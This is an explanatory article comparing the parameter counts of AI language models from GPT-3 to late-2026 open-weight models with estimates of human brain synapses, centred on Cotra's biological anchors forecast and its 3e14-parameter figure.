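# How the Sizes of Frontier AI Models Compare with the Human Brain, 2020–2026

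## Parameters, synapses and why size entered the forecast

The usual measure of an AI model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers in a neural network that are adjusted during training. People who compare AI models with brains usually compare parameters with synapses, the connections between neurons. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used this comparison to estimate when someone might build AI powerful enough to transform the world economy ("transformative AI", or TAI). Her central case was a model with about 300 trillion parameters, roughly the number of synapses in a human brain. GPT-3, the largest language model at the time, had 175 billion. The largest models of 2026 have between 1 trillion and 10 trillion, according to published sizes and outside estimates.

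Numbers like these are easier to handle in scientific notation. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a companion study at Open Philanthropy, uses a form in which 1e6 means a million, or a 1 followed by six zeros, and 4e8 means 400 million. In this form, GPT-3 has 1.75e11 parameters and Cotra's central figure is 3e14. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so raising the number after the "e" by one adds one order of magnitude. Cotra's figure is about 1,700 times GPT-3's parameter count, a little over three orders of magnitude. Estimates about the brain are so rough that a factor of two seldom matters, though a factor of a hundred does.

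### What a parameter does

An artificial neuron with two inputs has three parameters: two numbers called weights and one called a bias. The neuron multiplies each input by its weight, adds the two results, and then adds the bias. A large network contains many such neurons in layers, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next.

A language model handles text in tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. Each run of the network from input to output, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every token that could come next. To write a sentence, the software around the network picks one of those tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

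The arithmetic in a forward pass is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplications and additions. In the simplest networks, each parameter requires about one multiplication and one addition per forward pass. Cotra put the range for typical designs at 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter. At two FLOP per parameter, GPT-3 would do about 3.5e11 FLOP for each token. The ratio stays roughly constant within one family of designs, so a model with twice the parameters does about twice the arithmetic.

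Training finds good values for the parameters, which start out random. The training software feeds the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the token that actually came next, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the right token more probable. It repeats this over enormous quantities of text. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a plain-language summary of Cotra's report, describes training as "a massive amount of trial-and-error". Once training ends, the parameters normally stay fixed while people use the model.

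Running a model takes far less computation than training it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, which uses about 1e10 FLOP to classify one picture but took about 1e19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, played about five million games against itself in training. Cotra's forecast concerns the computation needed for training because a computer that could run a brain-sized model might still be far too slow to train one.

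### Total and active parameters

Some models do less arithmetic per token than their total number of parameters would suggest. A mixture of experts, for example, uses only some of its parameters for each token. Suppose a model has 20 billion parameters that are used for every token, plus eight "experts" of 10 billion parameters each. A routing component, small enough to ignore in the count, sends each token to two of the eight. The model has 20 + 80 = 100 billion total parameters, but only 20 + 20 = 40 billion are active for any one token. The computer has to hold all 100 billion in memory, but each token takes about as much arithmetic as it would in an ordinary model of 40 billion. Different tokens go to different experts, so the model may well use all its parameters over a few pages of text.

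In an ordinary ("dense") model the two counts are equal, and in 2020 the distinction could seem like a technicality. Cotra gave it one sentence, with the model GShard as her example. Karnofsky excluded mixture-of-experts models when he named GPT-3 the largest language model he knew of. For later models, the choice of count can considerably change a comparison with the brain. The total count is the better guide to how much a model can store, and the active count to how much computation it takes to run.

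### What a synapse is, and how many there are

A neuron sends signals along a fibre called the axon, which splits into branches at its far end. The junction where a branch meets another neuron, typically on one of the dendrites that receive signals, is called a synapse. A very thin gap separates the two cells there. When an electrical pulse, or spike, reaches the synapse, the sending cell can release chemicals that cross the gap and raise or lower the receiving cell's voltage. Neuroscientists often summarise the expected size of that effect as a single number, the synaptic weight. The weight changes with the past activity of both cells, and these changes are part of how brains learn.

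A synapse resembles a parameter in that each scales a signal passing from one unit to the next and changes with learning. But the idea that one synapse does the work of one parameter is an assumption of the forecast, not a finding of neuroscience. Cotra wrote conditionally of treating the two as "broadly analogous", and Karnofsky notes in a footnote that her method for comparing brains with models "essentially equates synapses to parameters". Carlsmith lists several kinds of signalling that a table of synaptic weights leaves out, including chemicals that influence whole groups of neurons and direct electrical junctions between cells. He also stresses that understanding of how the brain processes information is still limited.

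Synapses are hard to count because they are visible only under an electron microscope and begin to decay soon after death. Researchers therefore usually multiply the estimated number of neurons by the estimated number of synapses on each. Carlsmith uses about 100 billion neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, which gives 1e14 to 1e15 for the whole brain. Goriely (2024) argues in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that even the familiar figure of 86 billion neurons lacks proper justification and that estimates run from 61 to 99 billion. Counting conventions also differ. The storage estimate in *On human nanoscale synaptome* halves the product of neurons and synapses per neuron, on the ground that every synapse belongs to two neurons. Each of these differences changes the total by a factor of two or less, so most of the tenfold spread in Carlsmith's range comes from the number of synapses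 per neuron.

### What the forecast was for

Cotra released her report as a draft and warned in the accompanying note, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that the numerical estimates were "very much in flux". The report's structure was more settled. According to a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, Cotra divided the problem into two questions: how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and in which year a developer could afford that much. Her answer to the second rests on trends in the price of computation, the efficiency of algorithms and developers' willingness to spend.

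Cotra used "transformative" to describe a single model that, if people ran many copies of it, would change the world's course at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Her numerical test is economic growth, and Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* puts the threshold at world output growing by about 20 to 30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate. At that pace the world economy would double in under four years, compared with more than twenty now. The definition, as quoted in *How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines*, requires the software to produce this acceleration if people use it everywhere it would be profitable, so slow adoption would not disqualify a model.

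Nobody had trained such a model, so nobody could look up how much computation it required. Cotra used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and asked how much computation had gone into producing it. Because the question has no single answer, she worked with six hypotheses, the "biological anchors". Two of them do not depend on model size. The evolution anchor counts all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons, about 1e41 FLOP. The lifetime anchor counts what one brain performs between birth and age 32, with a median of about 1e28 FLOP after adjustments. A third, the genome anchor, gives the model as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

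The other three, the neural network anchors, are the ones that depend on brain-scale size. They assume a model that does about as much computation as a brain, with an allowance for less efficient design, and give it the 3e14 parameters that a 2020-type network running on that much computation would have. The three differ only in how much experience the model must go through, from seconds to years, before its developers can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. Cotra put 65% of her weight on these three anchors together, 10% each on the evolution and genome anchors, and 5% on the lifetime anchor. She kept the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor was too low.

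A model's size affects the computation needed to train it in two ways. A bigger model generally does more arithmetic at each step, as the FLOP-per-parameter ratio implies. Cotra also assumed that it needs more data, based on trends measured in existing networks. If one model has ten times the parameters of another and needs, say, five times as much text, training it takes about fifty times as much computation. Cotra expected researchers to limit parameter counts for this reason. She measured data in subjective seconds. One subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second, which is about three or four words for a reader. The total training computation is the computation per subjective second multiplied by the number of subjective seconds in training.

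With all the anchors combined, Cotra chose 2050 as her median year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, concludes that a forecast centred on the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". It attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress, which Cotra put at about 30% a year and later data put at about 200%. Model size is barely part of that explanation. But an error in one input can hide an error in another, so no one could tell from the date alone whether the parameter figure was badly off in either direction.

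Karnofsky suggested a more direct check, watching how models compare with animals of similar size. He set GPT-3's 175 billion parameters against about 1 trillion synapses in a house mouse's brain and 100 trillion in a human's. If the models looked more capable than the animals, he wrote, "we may be overestimating how large a model we would need" to automate science. The check is loose because a mouse and a language model do such different things. He raised a similar reservation about comparing AI systems with honeybees, which arguably perform a wider range of tasks.

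### Three yardsticks

Three numbers are enough to place any model on this scale.

| Yardstick | Notation | In words | Multiple of GPT-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synapses in a human brain, low estimate | 1e14 | 100 trillion | about 570 |
| Parameters in Cotra's central case | 3e14 | 300 trillion | about 1,700 |
| Synapses in a human brain, high estimate | 1e15 | 1,000 trillion | about 5,700 |

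On a logarithmic scale, 3e14 lies almost exactly halfway between the two synapse estimates. It is a central value, and Cotra's assumptions allowed anything from about 1e13 to 1e17 parameters. Karnofsky writes in his summary that a transformative model would need to be about ten times the size of a human brain, which can mislead. That factor appears to correspond to Cotra's allowance for computation, which she set at ten times her central estimate for the brain. She did not multiply the synapse count by ten to get her parameter figure.

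The largest models of 2026 have 1e12 to 1e13 parameters, which is 30 to 300 times fewer than the 3e14 in Cotra's central case. Models with about one hundredth of that number now pass examinations written for human experts, which raises the question of whether the figure was too high. However, a model could pass these examinations without coming near a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, which is much harder.

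## How the brain-scale figure of 3e14 parameters was derived

Cotra started from computation rather than the number of synapses. She estimated how much computation a transformative model would do per subjective second, then how many parameters a network of 2020 design would have if it did that much. She took computation first because it allows comparisons between very different kinds of program. Her example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which did an enormous amount of arithmetic but would look tiny by parameter count because it had few learned parameters.

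### How much computation the brain does

The first number comes from Carlsmith. His main approach, which he calls the mechanistic method, estimates how much arithmetic a computer would need to reproduce the signals that neurons send one another. He multiplies the brain's 1e14 to 1e15 synapses by the number of spikes that reach each synapse per second, and then by the FLOP needed to model each spike.

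Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and many older estimates of the brain's computing power assumed an average of about that rate. Carlsmith thinks this is too high, mainly because spikes use energy. He cites Lennie (2003), who calculated an average of about 0.16 spikes a second in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Lennie also found that an average of 1.8 spikes a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Recordings from living brains show rates between 0.01 and 10 a second, but electrodes may be more likely to pick up the most active cells. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, used several kinds of evidence to reach a best guess of 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, which Cotra quotes. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1, which gives 1e13 to 1e15 spikes arriving at synapses every second.

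In the simplest model of a synapse, a computer adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage each time a spike arrives. This takes one FLOP per spike at each synapse, or 1e13 to 1e15 FLOP per second for all the brain's synapses. The estimate excludes the computation that determines whether a neuron fires and the changes that occur during learning. With these included, Carlsmith finds 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP per second plausible.

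Other methods give results compatible with this. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computation needed to do what the retina does, scaled it up to the whole brain and got about 1e14 calculations per second. Anders Sandberg calculated a ceiling of about 2e22 operations per second from the minimum energy that physics requires for an irreversible operation. Carlsmith concluded that 1e15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 is needed.

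The parameter figure could be too high because Carlsmith estimated what would be enough to match the brain, which may be more than is necessary. He compares his project to studying an old bridge to find out how many bricks a new one would take. The old bridge can show that 100,000 bricks are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy on the work, expected the brain to be close to maximally efficient on at least some tasks that use most of its resources. If he is right, there is less room for a design that needs fewer resources, at least for a system that has to do everything a brain does. Carlsmith did not investigate Christiano's claim.

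### The allowance for less efficient designs

Cotra's central estimate for a transformative model is 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her central estimate for the brain. The factor of ten reflects how sophisticated she judged the network designs of 2020 to be. According to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 Astral Codex Ten blog essay about the forecast, the factor draws on comparisons between evolved and designed systems and rough comparisons between AI systems and animals.

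Christiano had briefly compared human technologies with their natural counterparts. He found that machines tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. Cotra thought the brain's computation per second was more like a running cost than a manufacturing cost, so the first range is the relevant one, and her factor of ten is at its low end.

One could also argue for a smaller penalty, because human designers can plan and evolution cannot, so a network might use its computation better than a brain does. Astral Codex Ten raises both possibilities before describing the comparisons that led to the penalty. Every later step scales with the penalty, so without it the same method would give about 3e13 parameters instead of 3e14.

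### From computation to parameters

The conversion requires knowing how much arithmetic each parameter does per second, which is the product of two numbers. The first is the FLOP per parameter in one forward pass, for which Cotra used her range of 1 to 100. Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, have high ratios because they reuse the same weights at many positions in an image. She excluded networks with ratios above 100 because most of them only process images, and she thought a transformative model would be more like language models or systems trained by trial and error.

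The second number is the number of forward passes per second. Cotra expected 0.1 to 10 to be sufficient, for three reasons:

- If parameters are like synapses, a model should use each one about as often as a synapse receives a spike, which is 0.1 to 2 times a second.
- People speak about 2.5 words a second, read about 4 and type a little more than 1. A language model that handles one token per pass would need a few passes a second to keep up.
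- Human reaction time is about 250 milliseconds, or about 100 for fighter pilots and the best video game players. A model that chose one action per pass would need 4 to 10 passes a second to react as fast.

These speeds are for a model working at a human pace. Researchers can run the same network much faster, and Cotra expected that some kinds of training would need thousands of passes a second.

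The conversion is then a single division:

parameters = FLOP per subjective second ÷ (FLOP per parameter per pass × passes per second)

The two ranges multiply to give 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. Dividing 1e16 by 1,000 gives 1e13 parameters, and dividing it by 0.1 gives 1e17. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain is coincidentally also 1e13 to 1e17, but it is in FLOP per second, while Cotra's is in parameters.

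On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the range from 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second is 10, which would give 1e15 parameters, the rounder figure that Astral Codex Ten uses. Cotra chose a ratio of about 30, or 1.5 orders of magnitude, which gives about 3e14. She expected researchers to use parameters sparingly, so she thought higher ratios somewhat more likely than lower ones.

An ordinary language model running at human speed performs about 10 FLOP per parameter per second, below the ratio of 30 behind the 3e14 figure. This assumes two FLOP per parameter per token and five tokens a second, roughly a fast reader's pace. Scaling up GPT-3's design to 1e16 FLOP per subjective second would therefore give about 1e15 parameters. The 3e14 figure assumes that later designs will use somewhat fewer parameters than GPT-3's for the same compute.

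Cotra remarked that her result was slightly smaller than the number of synapses in the brain. The two figures are not independent, because Carlsmith's estimate already uses the synapse count. With 1e15 synapses, one spike a second and one FLOP per spike, the brain's FLOP per second equals its number of synapses. Multiplying by 10 and dividing by 30 then gives a third of that number. If each spike took 100 FLOP to model, the same steps would give about 3e16 parameters, far more than the brain has synapses. The match therefore depends on the assumption that a synapse does very little arithmetic, and it is little evidence about whether a parameter and a synapse do the same work.

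### How well researchers know the synapse count

Nobody has counted the synapses in a human brain. Researchers have a complete wiring diagram for the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which took more than a dozen years to map even though the worm has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. In humans, they can reconstruct only small samples from electron-microscope images. A cubic-millimetre sample is about two millionths of the cortex, so any estimate of the total assumes that the rest of the tissue resembles the sample.

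Some published figures are more specific and fall within Carlsmith's range of 1e14 to 1e15. In his notes, he cites 1.8e14 to 3.2e14 from AI Impacts, and 2.4e14 for the cortex from Sarpeshkar (1997). Cotra's 3e14 is close to both. These estimates may rest on some of the same measurements, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

The cortex is arguably a better yardstick than the whole brain, since it handles much of language, planning and reasoning. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, estimates that the cortex has 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, or 19%. The 16 billion figure is uncertain, as the review cites three studies that found averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, and in each the count varied by 100% or more between individuals.

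Cutting the number of neurons to a fifth does not cut the number of synapses to a fifth. Most of the other 70 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement, and many of them are tiny cells with only a handful of inputs. Cortical neurons are much more heavily connected. There are three ways to estimate the cortex's total:

- **Counting spines.** Spines are small protrusions on dendrites where most excitatory synapses form. *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* cites about 1e14 of them in the human cortex. With 16 billion neurons, that is about 6,000 per neuron. The figure leaves out synapses that are not on spines, including most inhibitory ones.
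- **Multiplying density by volume.** The model in *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* assumes 6.6e8 synapses per cubic millimetre throughout the cortex. If the cortex has a volume of about half a litre, this gives 3.3e14.
- **Multiplying neurons by synapses per neuron.** The paper that cites the spine count also says that one pyramidal neuron, the main type of excitatory cell in the cortex, can form about 30,000 synapses. If all 16 billion neurons had that many, the total would be 4.8e14, which is probably too high because not every neuron reaches that number.

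The cortex alone therefore has roughly 1e14 to 5e14 synapses, a range that still includes 3e14. Counting only the cortex rules out the highest whole-brain estimates but barely changes the brain-scale figure. By this measure, the largest models of 2026, with 1e12 to 1e13 parameters, would be 10 to 500 times smaller than the cortex.

Young children have more synapses than adults because the developing brain forms a surplus and later removes part of it. The number of cortical neurons changes less with age. Two of the three studies in the review found no decline, and the third reported a loss of about 10%. A forecaster could reasonably use either the child's synapse count, because the brain does most of its learning in childhood, or the adult's, because the adult brain is fully developed. The difference is small compared with the tenfold range for the whole brain.

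### Much smaller sizes within the same forecast

In her genome anchor, Cotra keeps the 1e16 FLOP per subjective second but assumes about 7.5e8 parameters, one for each byte of the human genome. That is some 400,000 times fewer than in her central case. Each position in DNA holds one of four chemical letters, or two bits, so four positions make a byte and the whole genome takes about 750 million bytes. Cotra allows three orders of magnitude on either side, so her range runs from under a million parameters to about 7.5e11, which includes GPT-3's parameter count.

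This anchor is based on the idea that evolution searched through short genomes, each containing instructions for growing a large brain, rather than through all possible brains. If AI researchers could do something similar, they would train a small set of parameters that generates a very large computation. Each parameter would then have to account for about 13 million FLOP per second, compared with 0.1 to 1,000 in the networks Cotra knew of.

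She was sceptical that researchers could build such a system soon, and gave several reasons:

- An ordinary network requires little understanding of how the brain works. Cutting its parameters a millionfold would require much more specific knowledge, and would bring the work closer to ordinary programming.
- Fewer parameters would have saved researchers a great deal of training computation. If impressive results had been easy to get that way, they would probably have been doing it already.
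- Even with a suitable design, the usual training method of small adjustments might not be able to find good values for such compressed parameters.

She also looked at attempts to build systems that learn new skills quickly, such as unfamiliar video games. Mice and humans have genomes of about the same size. She calculated that if the genome set the cost of training, a system that could learn games like this would have cost only about $2.25 million in 2020. Nobody had succeeded in building one, and she counted this as substantial evidence against the anchor. Astral Codex Ten adds that the Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times the size of ours, so genome size is a poor guide to what an organism can do. Much of the human genome also has nothing to do with the brain.

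Cotra found a second reading of the anchor more convincing, though she doubted that one too. In this reading, the model is an ordinary large network, and the genome only limits how many of its training examples must be very long, lasting subjective years. Training then takes less compute, but the model is no smaller. So the 10% weight that Cotra gave the genome anchor is not a 10% chance that a small model would be enough.

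GPT-3's parameter count fits the genome anchor, but its computation does not. At five tokens a second it performs about 1.8e12 FLOP per second, several thousand times less than the 1e16 the anchor assumes. Today's models are closer to a scenario in Cotra's discussion of the lifetime anchor, which compares training with the computation a brain does while growing up. She wrote that this anchor would be most plausible if a transformative model needed only 1e11 or 1e12 FLOP per subjective second and had a similar number of parameters. She thought this "quite unlikely" because it would mean that human designs were much more efficient than the ones natural selection had found. The parameter counts in this scenario run from just below GPT-3's to the bottom of the 2026 range.

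### Where the uncertainty is

| Step | Value Cotra used | Range | Orders of magnitude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computation in the brain | 1e15 FLOP per second | 1e13 to 1e17 | 4 |
| Allowance for less efficient design | 10 times | 10 to 1,000 times, from Christiano's energy comparison | 2 |
| Computation per parameter | about 30 FLOP per second | 0.1 to 1,000 | 4 |

The brain estimate and the conversion have equally wide ranges, but the conversion is much easier to determine. Researchers can measure how much arithmetic a network does per parameter, and for language models running at human speed the answer is close to 10. Such measurements don't show how much computation the brain does, and Carlsmith's range only reflects what he finds plausible. He stresses that neuroscientists have no consensus. Most of the remaining uncertainty in the parameter figure therefore comes from the brain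 estimate. The figure also assumes that a transformative model must do about as much computation as a brain.

As Epoch AI also notes, Cotra said her largest source of uncertainty in the overall forecast was how much experience a model needs before its developers can judge a change to it. Her range runs from one to 1e9 subjective seconds. This input affects the compute needed for training but not the parameter count.

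Cotra's method can give sizes below the 1e13 parameters at the bottom of her range if the brain does less computation than she assumed. She got 1e13 by dividing her central estimate of 1e16 FLOP by her highest ratio, 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. Starting instead from the low end of Carlsmith's range, 1e13 FLOP per second, her factor of 10 gives 1e14, and her ratio of 30 then gives about 3e12 parameters, which is well within the sizes of the largest models of 2026. With a ratio of 1,000, the result would be 1e11, smaller than GPT-3.

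For simplicity, Cotra gave the parameter count the same probability distribution as the computation, shifted down by 1.5 orders of magnitude, instead of combining the extremes as above. The width of her parameter distribution therefore comes entirely from uncertainty about computation, not from the wide range of possible ratios between the two.

A model can also have 1e13 parameters without doing as much computation as Cotra assumed. An ordinary dense language model of that size, reading five tokens per second, performs about 1e14 FLOP per second, a hundredth of her central estimate of 1e16. A mixture-of-experts model with the same number of parameters performs even less.

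## Published model sizes, from GPT-3 to open models above a trillion parameters

A model is open-weight if anyone can download its parameters, which a short program can then count. For other models, readers have to trust the developer's stated size, if there is one. OpenAI published GPT-3's size in 2020 but has not published one for its flagship models since. According to Xataka's *Las empresas chinas lleva la delantera en modelos "pequeños" de IA*, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists parameter counts for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-4 and its successors have only outside estimates, so most recent models of known size are open-weight, and many of those are Chinese.

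### From GPT-3 to DeepSeek V3

OpenAI's GPT-3 was a dense model with 175 billion parameters, about 1,500 times as many as the 117 million in GPT-1 two years earlier. Other developers kept making models larger for a while. Microsoft and Nvidia built a dense model with 530 billion parameters in 2021, and Google's PaLM had 540 billion in 2022.

Google researchers had already passed a trillion parameters with mixtures of experts. Their largest Switch Transformer, in January 2021, had 1.6 trillion, and each of its sparse layers sent a token to a single expert. GLaM, that December, had 1.2 trillion, of which 97 billion were active for each token.

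After that, the leading models with known sizes got smaller. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) estimated that the largest frontier models at the end of 2024 had around 400 billion parameters. His one confirmed example was Meta's Llama 3.1, a dense model with 405 billion. The two open-weight models he ranked highest, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.3, had 123 billion and 70 billion, both fewer than GPT-3.

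In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Most large open-weight models released since then also have only a small share of their parameters active.

### Open-weight models in 2025 and 2026

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released a model with 1 trillion total parameters in July 2025, 32 billion of them active, according to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025). Around the same time, Z.ai's GLM line grew from 355 billion parameters in GLM-4.5 to 744 billion in GLM-5. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, from the end of 2025, had 309 billion.

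DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, has 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active parameters (Thompson, 2026). Meituan's LongCat-2.0 has the same total. These two were the largest Chinese models until July, according to Business Standard's *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals*.

That month, Moonshot announced Kimi K3. The model card on Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page lists 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active. Each sparse layer has 896 experts and uses 16 for each token. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* reports that open models had stayed at around 1 trillion parameters while developers improved their reinforcement learning (training by reward), and that Moonshot built a larger model because it expected those improvements to hit a ceiling if the underlying model never grew.

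*Moonshot AI releases ‘world’s largest open-source model’ Kimi K3* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a company representative who likened parameters to neural connections and said that the model's nearly 3 trillion parameters let it store more knowledge. The lowest usual estimate of the number of connections in a human brain is about 36 times Kimi K3's parameter count.

Other developers have released models of similar size since then:

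- Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters and about 95 billion active. Qwen4-Max, its successor in November, kept the total but cut the active count to 71 billion, according to Stegmüller, in *Qwen4-Max*. Alibaba has not released the weights of Qwen4-Max, so its size is only a claim.
- MiniMax, a Shanghai company, announced M4 on 3 December with 2.74 trillion total parameters and 66 billion active. As Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026) reports, MiniMax planned to publish the weights within a few weeks, after safety reviews.

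Western open-weight models are smaller. Mistral Large 4 has about 1 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active ones, and the French company trained it in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia processors (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk'*). Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion total and 42 billion active (Mint, 2026, *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance*). Amazon's Ergo, from 1 December, has 1.1 trillion total and 55 billion active (Shivam, 2026, *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*).

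As of early December 2026, Kimi K3 appears to be the largest model whose size is documented in a model card or technical report. In a November 2025 remark that Thompson quotes, Elon Musk said that his company xAI based Grok-3 and Grok-4 on a model with 3 trillion parameters and that Grok-5 has 6 trillion, more than twice Kimi K3's total. xAI has not published weights that confirm these numbers, and Grok-4 would be only 7% larger than Kimi K3. Alibaba's plans for Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5 include models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to Xataka.

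### How far these models are from the brain

Dividing a brain figure by a model's parameter count shows how many times smaller the model is. With a brain figure of 3e14, GPT-3 (1.75e11 parameters) is about 1,700 times smaller, and DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6e12 parameters) is about 190 times smaller.

The table applies the same division to models with both counts available. The last three columns use total parameters, rounded to two digits.

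| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Times below 1e14 | Times below 3e14 | Times below 1e15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | mid-2020 | 1.75e11 | 1.75e11 | 570 | 1,700 | 5,700 |
| GLaM | Dec 2021 | 1.2e12 | 9.7e10 | 83 | 250 | 830 |
| PaLM | Apr 2022 | 5.4e11 | 5.4e11 | 190 | 560 | 1,900 |
| Llama 3.1 | Jul 2024 | 4.05e11 | 4.05e11 | 250 | 740 | 2,500 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Dec 2024 | 6.71e11 | 3.7e10 | 150 | 450 | 1,500 |
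| Kimi K2 | Jul 2025 | 1e12 | 3.2e10 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Apr 2026 | 1.6e12 | 4.9e10 | 63 | 190 | 630 |
| Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 2.8e12 | 1.04e11 | 36 | 110 | 360 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Aug 2026 | 2.4e12 | 9.5e10 | 42 | 130 | 420 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Oct 2026 | 1e12 | 4.9e10 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Muse Spark Open | Oct 2026 | 8.16e11 | 4.2e10 | 120 | 370 | 1,200 |
| Qwen4-Max | Nov 2026 | 2.4e12 | 7.1e10 | 42 | 130 | 420 |
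| Ergo | Dec 2026 | 1.1e12 | 5.5e10 | 91 | 270 | 910 |
| MiniMax M4 | Dec 2026 | 2.74e12 | 6.6e10 | 36 | 110 | 360 |

Cotra's central figure is 1,700 times the size of GPT-3 and 110 times the size of Kimi K3. On a logarithmic scale, developers closed a little over a third of the gap in six years.

### When the largest published size would reach 3e14

Kimi K3 has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and came out about 6.1 years later. That is four doublings, one every 18 months or so, or growth of about 57% a year. A model with 3e14 parameters, Cotra's figure, would be 107 times the size of Kimi K3. If growth continued at 57% a year, the largest published model would reach that size in a little over 10 years (log(107) ÷ log(1.57)), around the end of 2036. It would reach 1e14 parameters in 2034 and 1e15 in 2039.

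The date depends heavily on which two models one picks:

| Growth measured between | Growth per year | Year a model reaches 3e14 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-1 and GPT-3 | about 39-fold | 2022 |
| Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 | 2.8-fold | 2031 |
| GPT-3 and Kimi K3 | 57% | 2036 |
| Switch Transformer and Kimi K3 | 11% | early 2070s |

Someone who extended the trend in 2020 would have expected a brain-sized model by 2022. The last row starts from the 1.6 trillion parameters Google had reached by January 2021. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the same total five years later, so the record for total parameters hardly rose until Kimi K3. Measuring growth from GPT-3 hides this because it compares a dense model with a sparse one.

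A single release can also shift the result. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the endpoint, growth since GPT-3 is about 45% a year and the projected date is 2040. Kimi K3, released three months later, makes that date more than three years earlier. The published record also leaves out the largest American models, any of which could be bigger. The calculation assumes that developers will keep choosing larger models, which they did not do between 2022 and 2024.

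### Why size stopped growing steadily

One reason is that researchers changed their minds about how much training data a model needs. The computation used in training is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters times the number of tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of computation can train a large model on a little text or a smaller one on more. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained many models of different sizes and fitted formulas to the results, which favoured large models. GPT-3 was trained on only about 1.7 tokens per parameter. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the exercise and found that about 20 tokens per parameter was better.

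DeepMind tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla trained on about four times as much text, so the two cost about the same to train. It did better than Gopher on almost every task, according to Xataka.

Under the later rule, the compute used to train GPT-3 would have produced a better model with about 51 billion parameters, less than a third of GPT-3's size. GPT-3 had 1.75e11 parameters and trained on about 3e11 tokens, which multiply to 5.25e22. With 20 tokens per parameter, the same product allows about 5.1e10 parameters and 1e12 tokens.

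This result explains a one-time drop in size. Erdil points out that the best model size still grows with the training budget under both sets of formulas. With ten times the computation, it becomes about 5.4 times larger under Kaplan's formula and about 3.2 times larger under Chinchilla's.

A second reason is the cost of running models for users, which Erdil calls inference demand. A developer pays for training once but pays for every token the model generates. When ChatGPT and GPT-4 brought in far more users than companies had expected, it made sense to train a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Such a model costs more to train than an equally good larger one, but less to run. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens, and the Llama 3 version of the same size on 15 trillion. Thompson gives an extreme case from 2026, a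 350-million-parameter model called LFM2.5 trained on about 80,000 tokens per parameter.

Erdil lists other pressures toward smaller models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, for example on text the large model has written, so users get much of the large model's quality at a lower price. Models also began to reason by generating extra text before they answer. If a model writes ten tokens of reasoning for each token the user sees, every answer costs about eleven times as much, which makes a cheaper model more attractive.

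Erdil also estimated that a company using 2024 hardware could serve a model near brain scale, with around 100 trillion parameters, for about $3,000 per million output tokens at 10 to 20 tokens a second. That is about a thousand times the price of Amazon's Ergo, at $3 per million, or MiniMax's M4, at $3.10. He guessed that models of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that spend more computation on thinking would beat the larger model for most customers, though he called this speculation. At the time, he gave about a 60% chance that frontier models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after the next generation came out.

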